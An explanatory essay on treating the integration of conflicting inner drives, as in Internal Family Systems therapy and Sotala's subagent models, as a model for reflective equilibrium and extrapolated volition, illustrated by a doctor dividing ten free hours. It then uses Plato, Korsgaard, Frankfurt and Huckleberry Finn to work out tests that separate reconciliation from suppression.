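# Integrating conflicting drives as a model for reflecting on and extrapolating values

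## What is integration of drives, and why compare it with reflection on values?

Integration of drives means resolving a conflict between a person's motives by arriving at one way of acting. Psychotherapists try to help clients do this, and some treat the conflicting motives almost as members of a family. Self-help writers in the rationalist community have adopted many of the same techniques. This online movement grew up around the forum LessWrong and studies how people can reason and decide better.

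Similar conflicts arise when people reflect on their values. A person may find that she has strong motives on both sides when she tries to make her moral judgments fit her principles, or when she asks what she would want if she knew more and thought longer. An AI system that must act on several values of its own could face a similar conflict. This suggests that the process therapists use might be a good model for all three cases. The main reason for caution is that a mind can seem integrated when one motive has only suppressed the others.

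### Drives, and four ways a conflict can end

Suppose a doctor has ten free hours a week. She wants to finish a research project, which could easily fill them all. She also wants to rest, and she feels guilty because she has not visited her father for months.

Each of these is a drive: a lasting source of motivation in a mind that pushes for its own outcomes and can conflict with others. Guilt that comes back every Sunday evening is a drive, but a craving for coffee that passes by noon is too brief to count. In Internal Family Systems, a therapy that Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s, the usual word is "part", which means a drive with its own feelings, beliefs and role. Writers who draw on economics or computer science prefer "subagent", and model each drive as an agent with its own goals. Using these terms doesn't imply that there are little people inside the doctor's head. Saying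 that a drive "accepts" a timetable means only that it has stopped pushing against it.

Integration is any process that turns a conflict between drives into one settled policy, such as a standing plan for the ten hours. The word is more useful when it doesn't imply praise, as it often does, because a conflict can end badly. A conflict can end in four ways.

In elimination, a drive ceases to exist. The doctor hands her data to a colleague, and a year later she no longer wants to do research.

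In suppression, a drive persists but no longer influences decisions. She gives all ten hours to the project. She still feels guilty on Sunday evenings, but the guilt no longer affects how she divides her time.

Compromise leaves the drives unchanged and partly satisfies each one. She might spend four hours on the project, three on rest and three with her father, while her drive towards research still pushes her to spend all ten on the project.

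In reconciliation, the drives themselves change until each can accept the policy without being suppressed. The doctor may discover that her guilt came from a fear that her father thought she had forgotten him, and had little to do with the number of hours. A regular Sunday lunch ends that fear. The pressure to finish the project may turn out to depend on a deadline that she set herself and can move.

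Reconciliation could easily leave her with the same four, three and three hours as compromise, so her calendar alone would not show which had happened. Even suppression could produce a balanced calendar. She might rest for three hours only because she does poor research when tired, while her wish for rest as such counts for nothing. The three differ in what the drives still motivate her to do, and in whether that motivation has any effect.

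A compromise also depends on an aggregation rule, which turns the wishes of several drives into one choice. The rule might give the drives equal shares, give the stronger drive more hours, or give each drive a veto. If the stronger drive gets more hours, a bad month at the hospital will strengthen the doctor's wish for rest and reopen the whole bargain. A doctor who has reconciled her drives has less to reopen, at least until her circumstances change.

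### Two kinds of reflection on values

Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's particular judgments and general principles fit together after mutual adjustment. John Rawls proposed it as a method for moral philosophy, and it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Suppose the doctor judges that she did wrong to miss her father's birthday for the lab. She also believes that people should put their time where it does the most good, and her research might help thousands of patients. She can give up the judgment, or she can amend the principle to make room for family and then test it on other cases. In the narrow form of the method, she only makes her existing beliefs consistent. In the wide form, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, and may change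 her views substantially. Guilt makes the judgment vivid and ambition makes the principle attractive, so when she adjusts one to fit the other, she may also be choosing between two drives.

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want under improved conditions, such as knowing more and thinking longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) was looking for a goal to give a very powerful AI, and illustrated the idea with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so although Fred has decided on A, in an obvious sense he wants B. Arbital's online encyclopedia article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists three ways to extrapolate a single person's volition: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some increase in self-control. The last of these involves inner conflict, because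 if the doctor gains self-control, some part of her gains control over another. The article acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts ought to control which.

More knowledge would not answer that question for her. Even if she learned exactly how lonely her father is and how much the project matters, she would still have only ten hours, and satisfying her drives would take more than ten. Yudkowsky calls a volition that contradicts itself a "muddle", as when a man would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't get one. A doctor has this kind of muddle if she thinks about her father whenever she is at the lab and about the lab whenever she is with him.

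LessWrong's page on extrapolated volition lists reflective equilibrium among the idea's closest antecedents in academic philosophy, along with theories on which the good for a person is what an ideally informed adviser would recommend. Since extrapolated volition and reflective equilibrium are related, it would not be surprising if they shared a difficulty.

### Where the comparison comes from

The idea that one person may contain several sources of motivation goes back at least to Plato. On a standard interpretation, set out in Singpurwalla's *Plato and Tripartition of Soul*, the Socrates of the early dialogues recognises reason as the only ultimate source of motivation, while the *Republic* divides the soul into reasoning, spirited and appetitive parts. The just person in *Republic, Book IV, 443b-445a* has attained self-mastery and brought the three into harmony. These parts may be fairly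 close to subagents: *Agency in Plato's Republic* argues that even the appetitive part can reason about means to ends and form a conception of its own good. In the twentieth century, Jungian analysis, psychosynthesis and gestalt therapy all worked with inner parts, and Internal Family Systems followed. The rationalist discussion linked inner conflict to extrapolated volition from its start in December 2009, when Wei Dai (2009), in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, described a toy mind made of two subagents and offered it as a test for anyone who hoped to "extract" or "extrapolate" human preferences. A follow-up in August 2010 expanded the model. Nearly a decade later, Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, argued that the picture of a human being as one agent acting on beliefs and goals is a "leaky abstraction", a simplification that sometimes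 fails to predict what people do, and developed a version of Internal Family Systems and a theory of how disagreeing subagents come together. *Why Control Creates Conflict, and When to Open Instead*, a post from April 2026, claims that attempts at control shut down communication and so worsen the conflict, and that many techniques in therapy and mediation are based on easing off in order to understand the other side. The post invites readers to test this for themselves and does not claim to have proved it.

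### The argument in four steps

The case for using integration as a model runs as follows.

1. Several drives, which conflict with one another, carry a person's values.
2. Integration can end the conflict without losing what the drives cared about.
3. Reflection on values faces the same conflict.
4. So integration is a good model for reflection.

Premise (1) has some theoretical support. *Why Subagents?*, another post from the rationalist forums, describes an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom when it has pepperoni, and mushroom to pepperoni when it has mushroom, so it never agrees to a swap. Such an agent need not be exploitable, so its preferences are not obviously foolish, yet no utility function over toppings (a fixed score for each topping, with the higher score always preferred) describes what it does. Its behavior is easy to describe with two subagents, one that likes pepperoni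 and one that likes mushroom, if either can refuse a trade. The doctor may be similar. Whether she already spends her Sundays with her father or at the lab, she will not switch. Subagents fit these choices, but so would a plain reluctance to change. The Socrates of the early dialogues would reject the premise. He thinks that people always do what they believe is best, so in his view the doctor has one source of motivation and perhaps a mistaken belief about how to spend her time.

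Premise (2) would be fully true only if drives were reconciled, because elimination and suppression lose what some drive aimed at, and compromise usually loses part of it. The premise therefore amounts to the strong claim that conflicting drives can often change enough to accept a common policy. Wei Dai's toy model of a mind gives a reason for doubt. It has two subagents, and the unconscious "master" can rewrite the goals of the conscious "slave" without the slave noticing. A mathematician with such a mind may suddenly feel that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and turn to politics because the master has found a better route to status. From the inside, this could pass for reconciliation, since the conflict is gone and the mathematician can sincerely report a change of heart. But the change took no account of the love of mathematics, and nothing that love aimed at survives in the new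 career.

Rawls's version of reflective equilibrium casts doubt on (3). He admits only "considered judgments", which a person makes when she is well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. If that filter works, it removes much of the conflict between drives before reflection begins, leaving less for integration to resolve. The filter is sensible for questions about justice between strangers, but it looks much too strong for the doctor. She stands to gain or lose by nearly every judgment about her own free hours, and the thought of her father upsets her, so she would have very few judgments left to reflect with. Rawls would also let people discard judgments that they make with hesitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that this can add to the distortion the method is supposed to correct, and gives the example of a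 person with far-right commitments who feels a faint, hesitant pull towards equality. If that person discards the hesitant judgment at the start, only the more confident ones can affect the result. This is close to the worry about suppression, and it suggests that (3) is more defensible than Rawls's filter makes it look.

Even if all three premises hold, (4) does not strictly follow, because two processes can face the same problem and need different solutions. Yudkowsky gives an example where this seems to happen. Fred wants to kill Steve. He says his reason is that Steve hurts people, but the real cause is his hatred of Steve, and Fred also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Psychologists call a desire ego-dystonic if the person wishes to be without it, and ego-syntonic if the person is glad to have it. Yudkowsky would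 exclude the decision to kill Steve from Fred's volition. Good reflection then looks more like eliminating a drive than reconciling it with the others, and a process that tried to preserve the aim of every drive would misjudge Fred's volition.

A defender of integration can answer that the hatred probably protects something Fred cares about, perhaps his safety, and that he could stay safe without wanting to kill. The comparison is reasonably good if that answer works for most drives, but if it works only for mild ones, integration will be a good model for cases like the doctor with ten free hours and a poor model for cases like Fred's.

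## How does Internal Family Systems bring parts into agreement?

Internal Family Systems (IFS) starts from the idea that Fred's hatred might protect something he cares about. Schwartz was a family therapist in the early 1980s when clients with eating disorders began telling him about arguments between parts of themselves. One client, whom he calls Diane, had a pessimistic voice that kept telling her she was hopeless. Schwartz (2001) recalls in *Introduction to the Internal Family Systems Model* that he had her ask the voice why. The answer that came to her was that it wanted to keep her from taking risks and getting hurt. He thought that if this was true, she might be able to negotiate a different role for it.

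Such an answer needn't sound like a voice. Schwartz describes getting a thread of thoughts when he questions his own stage fright.

### The parts and the Self

IFS sorts parts by the job they do. Exiles are young parts that carry the pain of a frightening or humiliating experience, and the rest of the mind keeps them out of awareness. Managers run daily life so that nothing stirs the exiles, perhaps by striving, criticising or looking after everyone else. Firefighters react once an exile has stirred, and suppress the feeling with whatever works fast, such as drinking or binge-eating. According to the Center for Self Leadership's *Basic Assumptions of the IFS Model*, managers and firefighters share the goal of keeping exiles away and differ only in strategy. Many writers call both kinds protectors.

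A burden is an extreme belief, emotion or fantasy that a part carries but that doesn't belong to its nature. Blending happens when a part takes over so fully that the person sees the world through it, as people do during a quarrel. The Self is the calm and curious state that appears when no part has blended. Schwartz holds that everyone has a Self and that it isn't a part, though its neutrality is open to question.

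Suppose the doctor failed an entrance exam at eleven, and her father barely spoke to her that evening. An exile still carries the shame and the belief that he notices her only when she succeeds. Her drive to fill all ten free hours with research is a manager, which keeps her producing results so that nothing reminds her of that evening. When a journal rejects her paper, the shame comes back, and a firefighter keeps her watching television until two in the morning. Her Sunday guilt is another manager, which scolds her so that she won't lose her father. Her wish for rest may carry no burden.

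### A session with the doctor

The doctor sees a therapist because she can't stop working. The therapist asks her to find the drive towards research as a sensation in her body. She notices that her jaw tightens when she imagines a Sunday away from the lab, which gives her something to attend to.

When asked how she feels towards this part, the doctor says she hates it because it has taken away time with her father. An IFS therapist would take this hatred as coming from the guilt, since the Self is supposed to be curious about every part. The doctor therefore asks the guilt to step back. Diane needed only one such request, but others need more. In *The Larger Self* (2004), an article for the magazine Psychotherapy Networker, Schwartz describes Margie, who had fought anorexia for 19 years. She asked an angry part, a part tired of the battle and a confused part to step back in turn, and only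 then said she wanted to help the eating disorder. The doctor likewise repeats the request until her hatred gives way to curiosity, a process called unblending. Schwartz doesn't ask clients to try to feel compassion, which he says emerges by itself once the other parts have moved aside.

Now the doctor can ask her drive towards research what it fears would happen if it eased off. Schwartz calls this witnessing: asking about a part and listening with curiosity. His client Ted learned in this way that his inner critic pushed him to be perfect so that nobody else would criticise him. The doctor's drive fears that if she slows down, people will see that she is ordinary. She also realises that she set the March deadline herself, to keep up the pressure.

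She waits before turning to the memory behind this fear. The Center for Self Leadership lists working with an exile too early among therapists' common mistakes. The therapist first explains how the work can avoid the outcome the manager dreads, and they negotiate the pace. They go no further without the manager's permission, which it might give on condition that they stop if the shame threatens to spoil her Monday clinic.

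With it, the doctor turns to the eleven-year-old. She pictures herself as an adult watching the silent supper, and stays with the girl until the girl seems to feel understood. Then she imagines bringing the girl out of that kitchen into the present. Schwartz does a brief version of this before giving a talk. He imagines holding the schoolboy he once was, reminds him that he isn't the one who has to speak, and feels the knot in his stomach loosen in less than a minute. But years earlier, he had spent several hours getting to know that part.

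The next step is to release the burden. *The Session*, a case report from 2011, describes a client called Angie, who found a teenage girl among her parts. The girl carried beliefs and feelings that Angie saw as "knots of wood all over her". Angie imagined the girl taking out the knots and burning them, and afterwards the girl felt light. The doctor's own girl believes that her father notices her only when she succeeds, and the doctor might picture her dropping that belief into a river.

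Finally, the therapist goes back to the protectors. The manager no longer has to keep a painful evening out of mind, so it can choose a new role. Schwartz suggests that an explosive temper can become assertiveness. The doctor's drive might settle for careful work in whatever hours it gets, and she moves the deadline to the summer. Her guilt also needs attention, but its fear is about the present, so she can answer it directly by arranging the Sunday lunches with her father.

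The Self still decides how to divide the ten hours. In the Center for Self Leadership's outline, the parts provide input and respect the Self's "ultimate decision making". A protector can therefore delay the process, but it can't veto the timetable.

### Why the method looks like a good model

Integration works as a model only if conflicts between drives can end without losing what the drives cared about. IFS makes three strong claims that support this. The first is that every part wants something good for the person. The second is that no part has to be eliminated, because therapy aims to transform parts instead. The third is that a part changes its role only when something answers its fear, so force doesn't work. Schwartz writes in *The Larger Self* that when he joined clients in trying to get rid of destructive rage, it often grew stronger, or was hidden for a time and came back in another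 form. If these claims are right, a person doesn't have to choose which of her drives to sacrifice.

The Center for Self Leadership says that parts want something positive "for the individual", so their good intentions may not benefit other people. Fred's hatred could protect Fred very well and still be very bad for Steve.

The claim that no part has to be eliminated depends heavily on what counts as a burden. If Fred's wish for Steve's death is a burden, therapy can remove the wish completely and still keep the part that held it. That is surely the right result for Fred, but less obviously right for the doctor, who may have wanted to finish by March for reasons unrelated to shame. Somebody has to decide which desires belong to a part and which are burdens, and the outline gives no test beyond describing burdens as extreme.

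### Sotala's robot

Sotala at first thought IFS was nonsense, but he changed his mind after noticing things in his own practice that the model predicted. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019), he designs a robot to try to show how a mind could come to work the way IFS describes without any little people inside it.

The robot learns by trial and error, but some errors could destroy it, so it has sensors for damage. When they detect serious damage, the robot permanently stores the situation and the moments that led up to it. It uses these memories, which correspond to exiles, to train a fear model that estimates how likely a new situation is to end in catastrophe. After burning its finger on one stove, for example, the robot becomes wary of other stoves. But the fear model gives a warning only when danger is close, so the robot also creates a manager, a subprogram that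 learns which actions tend to set off the fear model and blocks them early. Once the fear model has been set off, a firefighter gets the robot away from the danger.

These subagents compete for a workspace that holds one item at a time, roughly the contents of consciousness. They vote, and an item's chance of getting in is proportional to its votes. The robot acts on an intention only if it stays in the workspace for several steps, so a minority can often block an action. Suppose the doctor's mind worked like this, with invented numbers. Her intention to visit her father has 60 percent of the votes and must win five draws in a row. If the draws are independent, the chance of that is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. If her manager stopped opposing the visit and the share rose to 90 percent, the chance would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. In this model, someone can mean to visit her father, never decide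 against it, and still keep getting distracted before she leaves.

Blending also has a mechanical explanation, which is that a manager can send defensive thoughts straight into the workspace, where they feel like the person's own view of the facts. If she pictures the manager as a figure across the room, she labels those thoughts as coming from one part of her mind. The parts don't have to be vivid characters. Sotala says his own feel more like bodily sensations and "shards of desire", and that IFS still works very well for him. He thinks the Self is just the state in which no subagent has an outsized share of the votes.

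A mind built like this tends to accumulate protectors. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019), Sotala imagines Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with people. One protector makes him say yes to everything. This leaves him no time for himself as an adult, but saying no still feels dangerous, so a second protector keeps him away from anyone who might ask for something. He still promises too much, so a third protector makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an excuse people accept.

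Sotala sees this as a crude way of staying coherent, where being coherent means changing to a better strategy once one becomes aware of it. Eric feels that he is failing, but each new protector fixes a problem that the previous ones caused. The mind can also stay coherent by returning to the original memory and checking whether the danger still exists. If it doesn't, the protectors can relax. This would explain why an IFS therapist works with the exile even though the client came to complain about a protector.

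The reconstruction explains a lot, including why willpower fails and why protectors overreact to old dangers. It isn't independent evidence for IFS, because Sotala built the robot to resemble IFS. He says he is arguing only that something like IFS could be true. The reconstruction also assumes that the danger is out of date. If the doctor would lose her job without results by March, her manager's fear is accurate, and going back to the exam won't change that.

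The two accounts also differ on where parts come from. The Center for Self Leadership holds that experience affects parts but doesn't create them, while in Sotala's version catastrophes create them. This difference affects the claim that no part has to be eliminated. Sotala agrees that protectors can take on healthier roles, but he also writes of "disassembling the protections" when a danger has passed. If a mind can build a protector, it can presumably take one apart, and some of what Schwartz calls a change of role may be elimination.

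### Why drives resist merging

According to Sotala, disagreeing subagents can come together because many systems in the brain work on something at once when it becomes conscious. Beliefs that had been kept apart can then correct each other. He discusses Walter, a patient in cognitive behavioral therapy who judged himself more harshly than he would have judged a friend. Admitting the double standard didn't help Walter much. He improved when he had to work out arguments that would convince a friend, because the arguments then convinced him too.

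Integration doesn't happen automatically because comparing every belief with every other would take far too long, so the brain mostly waits until it notices a contradiction. Integration also takes skill, and Sotala thinks that subagents sometimes resist it. Suppose someone believes that she has a good reason not to abandon a friend. A part that values the friend may block any attempt to re-examine this belief. A therapist could reassure the part that learning the truth would only give her the option of ending the friendship. Sotala points out that this reassurance may be false. If other subagents already want the friend gone and only the belief holds them back, correcting it will end the friendship.

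The doctor's drive towards research is in much the same position. As long as she believes in the March deadline, she keeps giving research the same hours. Once she sees that she made the deadline up, she may give most of those hours to rest and her father. The drive stands to lose that time, so it may well keep her from questioning the deadline.

A drive can also resist when there is no false belief to protect. Sotala notes that most people would refuse to find out exactly how good heroin feels, because the knowledge might make them want it more. Yudkowsky once said he would never take a pill that simulated the joy of scientific discovery. He wants to make real discoveries, and the pill might weaken that aim.

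### When the drives agree on the facts

Unlike the robot story, the pill example shows that two drives can still conflict when both have the same true beliefs. Shared true beliefs would end a conflict of belief, but not a conflict of ultimate aims, because drives in the second kind want different things for their own sake.

Sotala treats conflicts as matters of belief wherever he can. When someone who can't drop a bad habit says she knows she should, he argues that she doesn't know it, because some of her subsystems remain unconvinced. He even attributes the pull of immediate rewards partly to doubt about whether distant ones will arrive. Such doubt surely explains some of the pull, but a person can be certain that her pension will arrive and still want the money now.

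His own account of decisions has room for something besides belief. Subsystems bid for actions, and the strength of a bid depends on how likely the subsystem thinks it is that the action is best, and on how much weight its concerns get. Put as simply as possible, the score of an action a is

score(a) = w₁p₁(a) + w₂p₂(a) + …

where p₁(a) is the probability that the first subsystem gives to a being best, and w₁ is the weight of its concerns. Better information can correct the probabilities. But suppose the doctor's drive towards research judges a Sunday by what it does for the project, while her guilt judges it by what it does for her father. One gives the lab a probability close to 1, the other gives the visit a probability close to 1, and both are right by their own standards. The outcome then depends on the weights, which aren't claims about the world that evidence could refute. Sotala suggests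 that evolution and culture shape them in ways that favor genetic fitness on average. It's hard to see why the doctor should defer to that.

Suppose therapy has worked, the old shame has gone, and her father knows she hasn't forgotten him. Neither drive now rests on a mistake. Her father is eighty-four and would love to see her far more often, and the project will help patients only if she gives it all ten hours.

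IFS has already helped her see that this is her real conflict, and that much of what felt like devotion to research was fear of being ordinary. In most of Schwartz's cases, the parts share an aim and disagree about how to achieve it. Ted's critic wanted to spare him criticism, which Ted presumably wanted too, but they disagreed about whether constant attack was a good way to do it. However, Schwartz's clients came to him about feelings and impulses they couldn't control, so we can't tell from their cases how often a conflict of aims remains once the fear has gone.

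IFS also lets her decide calmly, by listening to both drives and choosing as the Self. But she can be calm and still not know how much help to patients an hour with her father is worth. She will probably compromise or decide against a drive that isn't mistaken. That drive may push less once it has been heard, but it will still be unsatisfied.

Her aims might also change. Sotala doubts that people's values and beliefs are sharply separate, since new experience can change what they want. After six months of long Sundays with her father, the doctor may care less about the project. Both drives could then accept the new timetable, which would count as reconciliation. But six months in the lab might have changed her just as much in the other direction. If her drive towards research could have foreseen the effect of those Sundays, it would have had the same reason to resist them that Yudkowsky had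 for refusing the pill.

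## How can reconciliation be told apart from suppression?

Suppose the doctor now gives most of her ten free hours to her father and has felt calm about this for six months. She may have reconciled her drives, or she may have become good at not thinking about the project. Four tests can help her tell which has happened.

1. Influence: does the drive's concern still affect what she chooses?
2. Stress: does the drive come back when she is tired, tempted or unobserved?
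3. Effort: does she have to work to keep to the settlement?
4. Consent: would the drive, as it was before, have accepted the process that changed it?

A reconciled drive should still have influence, cause little trouble under stress, and need little restraint. The consent test is needed because a process could produce all three results by quietly replacing what a person wants, as the hidden master does to the mathematician in Wei Dai's toy model.

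### The man who saves his money

Plato gives an early portrait of suppression in Book VIII of the *Republic*. A young man sees his father lose his property or even his life in the courts. Poor and frightened, the son gives up his father's love of honor and turns to making money. He works hard, buys only necessities and has a reputation for honest dealing. Plato calls him oligarchic because the love of wealth rules him, as the rich rule an oligarchy. He also has wilder desires, which he holds down "by compulsion and fear" because he is afraid for his money, not because he has come to see that it is better not to satisfy them.

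Plato would look for these desires in places where the fear doesn't apply. If the man becomes an orphan's guardian, he can cheat the child with little risk of punishment, and when he can spend other people's money, his expensive tastes come out. In Book IX he adds that lawless desires appear in dreams, even in people who seem respectable. So the stress test can use any change that removes whatever was holding the drive back, not only hardship. Guilt holds back the doctor's drive towards research, so she might learn something if her father went to stay with her sister for a month. She would naturally work more, but if she works until two every night and dreads his return, the drive is probably as strong as ever.

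The oligarchic man also pays for his self-control. He rarely wins a public contest, because winning would mean spending freely, and he fears that this would wake his other desires. He fights with a small part of his resources, usually loses, and stays rich. An effort test that asked only about strain would miss this cost. People can escape strain by avoiding certain situations, so the test should count what they avoid as well. If the doctor feels at peace but hasn't dared to open a journal since the spring, she is still working to keep the peace. (Psychologists have studied a similar difference, between motives that people have made their own and motives that work by inner pressure.)

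The influence test can also mislead, because a drive can be active without pursuing anything of its own. In Plato's image, reason and ambition crouch like slaves beside the throne of this man's greed. Greed lets reason work out only how to make more money, and lets ambition admire only the rich. The doctor could check whether her wish for rest is in the same position by asking whether she would still rest if resting stopped helping the project.

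Plato says the oligarchic man's better desires mostly win and that he is more respectable than many people. But he is at war with himself, and Plato calls him a double man.

### Refusing a drive without fighting it

In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (1999) tries to explain what the double man lacks. She contrasts two pictures of the mind. In the first, the combat model, reason and passion are rival forces, and a person acts on whichever wins. Korsgaard finds this puzzling. If acting badly means that passion has overcome the person, acting well seems to mean only that reason has overcome the person, and it is unclear who the person is apart from reason and passion.

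In the constitutional model, which Korsgaard finds in both Plato and Kant, the parts of a mind have different jobs, as the offices of a state do. Appetite proposes something, reason decides whether to do it, and spirit, the part that feels anger and pride, carries out the decision. A thirsty person's thirst does the same job, proposing that she drink, whether reason approves because the drink is safe or refuses because it would make her ill.

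On this model, a drive can be overruled and still be integrated, provided that it is considered again in later decisions and the outcome depends on what is at stake. The doctor might turn down a Sunday at the lab because it is her father's birthday, but agree to one when an experiment can't wait. If she would refuse whatever was at stake, her drive towards research has no real part in her decisions.

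Korsgaard also helps with choosing which stresses to test. A person who lives for honor does well until the right thing looks disgraceful. He may fight bravely for his city but be unable to surrender when surrender would be best for it. The oligarchic man's weak point is temptation. Each holds together only while circumstances allow, whereas Plato's just person is supposed to hold together even on the rack. Yet Korsgaard also imagines a decent person who gives up a military secret under torture, and argues that she was committed to keeping it even though she failed. Nearly anyone will break under enough pressure, so ordinary stresses, such as a bad week or an unexpected free evening, are usually more informative.

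A person can also do well on most of the tests without having settled anything. Korsgaard describes Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam, feels restless and goes for a walk. A tempting book title draws him towards a shop, but before he reaches the book a friend takes him off for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer and in too much pain to study. Jeremy suppresses none of his desires, and all of them influence him. He spends no effort keeping to a policy because he doesn't have one. The tests are useful only once a conflict has ended in a policy.

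The consent test raises a harder problem, which Korsgaard discusses for states in *Kant and the Constitutional Model*, a section of her later book *Self-Constitution*. A hundred people want to form a state. Ninety-eight want democracy, and two want Solomon to rule alone. The ninety-eight can't settle the matter by outvoting the two, because they disagree about whether the majority should rule. Strictly, only a unanimous choice would be legitimate, and they are very unlikely to get one. Drives have the same problem. In the spring, the doctor's drive towards research would have favored any process that ended with ten hours in the lab.

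It is more reasonable to ask about the process and leave the result open. Korsgaard points out that a jury's acquittal stands even if evidence of guilt turns up later, because its authority comes from the procedure. Someone can accept trial by jury and still lose her case. On an evening when she is absorbed in her work, the doctor could ask herself whether she would agree to a process that considered the project fully and might still decide against it. She may well agree to that, but she would be less likely to agree to six months of Sundays that would make her care less about the project whatever its merits.

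A change that fails the consent test isn't necessarily suppression. Some people who never wanted children come to love the ones they have, although they would earlier have refused to be changed in this way. It would be odd to call that suppression if the other three tests showed no sign of it.

### Can a person disown a desire?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that a person could be whole without reconciling all her drives. In one of his examples, a man wants to compliment an acquaintance and notices that he also wants, out of jealousy, to hurt him. Frankfurt holds that if the man decides he wants no part of the jealousy, the wish to hurt becomes external to him, roughly as a muscle spasm is, although it still occurs in his mind. The man is wholehearted if he endorses the wish to be kind without reservation, even if the jealousy keeps coming back. This is still suppression, but he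 does it openly and for a good reason.

Velleman (2009), in *Identification and Identity*, objects that disowning a desire can itself make a person ill. His example is the Rat Man, a patient of Freud's who had obsessive thoughts about a torture that used rats. The man both loved and hated his father but couldn't admit the hatred. He also had divided feelings about the woman he loved. Freud reports that the man once moved a stone out of the road in case her carriage hit it, then decided that this was absurd and felt compelled to go and put it back.

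In Velleman's view, the Rat Man had done roughly what Frankfurt recommends. He had sided with his love and treated his hatred as no part of himself. Plenty of people have mixed feelings about their fathers and stay well. The Rat Man became ill because of how he dealt with these feelings, and he needed to accept the hatred as his own to recover.

Frankfurt's best reply is that the Rat Man hid his hatred and never disowned it, since nobody can disown a feeling he doesn't know he has. The man with the jealous wish notices it, admits it and gives the compliment anyway, and he does nothing like what the Rat Man did with the stone. Frankfurt's view also allows a good deal of self-acceptance. Holton (2009) explains in *Identification*, his lecture notes on Frankfurt, that identifying with a desire means accepting it, which needn't involve endorsing it. The Rat Man could then accept that he hates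 his father, think the hatred unfair and decline to act on it.

This reply seems right about repression, but the more fully the Rat Man accepts the hatred as his own, the less wholehearted he is in his love. Lippitt (2015) argues in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man* that an important kind of forgiveness inherently involves ambivalence, which an ideal of wholeheartedness can't easily accommodate. The doctor might forgive her father for his silence after the entrance exam and still feel angry when she remembers it. It would be strange to insist that she hasn't forgiven him until she disowns the anger.

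In practice, someone who says "that isn't really me" may not know whether she is disowning a desire or hiding from it. The Rat Man didn't acknowledge that his hostility influenced what he did, but it still led him to go back along the road and put the stone back. So the influence test should also cover conduct that a person can't explain. If the doctor is late for lunch with her father every Sunday and never knows why, she should be slow to conclude that her drives are reconciled.

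### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Even a person who openly disowns a drive may disown the wrong one. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, an essay by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, discusses an episode from Mark Twain's novel in which Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. As their raft nears the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience torments him, because he has learned to think of Jim as Miss Watson's property. He sets out in a canoe to report Jim. But when two armed men hunting runaway slaves ask who is on the raft, Huck can't give Jim up, and he leads them to think that his father is on board with smallpox. He goes back feeling that he has done wrong.

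Akrasia is acting against one's own judgment of what is best. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, discuss inverse akrasia, in which doing so is right. Theories that identify a person with her reflective judgment have trouble explaining why Huck seems to deserve praise for his lie, because they would trace it to something alien in him. Arpaly and Schroeder propose that praise and blame depend on how well the motives behind an act fit into the whole personality. A motive fits well if it is deep and doesn't conflict with the person's other deep beliefs and desires. Sympathy may be a large part of Huck's character even if he disowns his sympathy for Jim.

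This is a good reason not to assume that the drive a person disowns is the worse one. It is less clear that the deeper drive is the better one. Huck grew up with slavery, and his belief in it may be as deep as his friendship with Jim. If he had handed Jim over, the proposal might also have excused him too easily, because the betrayal would have clashed with much else in his character. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* challenges views of this kind. Its title refers to the case of someone who obeys a mistaken conscience.

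The novel may not support the usual reading of Huck. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the book, especially its final part, doesn't support the lessons Bennett and Arpaly draw. In that part, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate pretend prison escape, which keeps Jim locked up much longer than necessary.

Readers may also be finding their own values in Huck. A post from Oxford University Press (2015) describes a study in which Newman, Knobe and Bloom asked people about a man who believes homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. Liberals tended to think his feelings showed who he was deep down. The post concludes that people's prior moral views seem to determine what they count as someone's true self. A reader who hates slavery will naturally see Huck's sympathy as his true self. She is right that slavery is wrong, but she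 didn't learn this by examining how Huck's motives fit together.

### Three hard cases

Frankfurt wrote about an addict who hates his craving and wants not to act on it. Suppose this man has gone two years without heroin. The craving no longer affects whether he takes the drug, but it comes back after a funeral. He takes a longer route home to avoid one street and never carries much cash. At the height of the craving, he would have refused any process that would end his heroin use. All four tests point to suppression, yet he has done very well. The tests describe what has happened to a drive, but they don't settle whether it should have happened.

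An IFS therapist would probably treat the craving as a firefighter and look for the pain it numbs. If the man finds such a pain and a better way to get through a bad night, he may reconcile part of the conflict. But some of the craving may be only the effect of repeated doses, with no concern behind it to reconcile. He can suppress that craving or wait for it to fade.

He could also have ended the conflict by arranging his whole life around heroin. Plato's tyrannical man, the worst character in the *Republic*, lives like this under a single obsession. In a note, Korsgaard compares him to a psychotic who can organise everything else around a delusion but loses his grip on the world, and she distinguishes his problem from the fragile unity of the oligarchic man. An addict of this kind would find no fault with his settlement if he tested only the craving, which has full influence and meets no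 resistance. He would also have to test his other drives, such as his love for his daughter, to see what he had given up.

It seems possible for a person to be thoroughly unified around something bad, which is a problem for anyone who relies too much on inner harmony. Rose-Barry (2017) argues in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* that Korsgaard's account of action fails to deal adequately with evil.

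The tests give more mixed results for a prejudice that a person hates. A manager might have grown up hearing that people from a certain region are dishonest. She no longer believes it, but she still feels a flicker of distrust when she reads an applicant's address. She is ashamed of this, so she has a colleague remove the addresses. The distrust now has no influence on her shortlist, and keeping it out takes her almost no effort, so she would look reconciled by the effort test alone. Interviews are a better guide, because at the end of a long day she may hear an accent and start asking harder questions.

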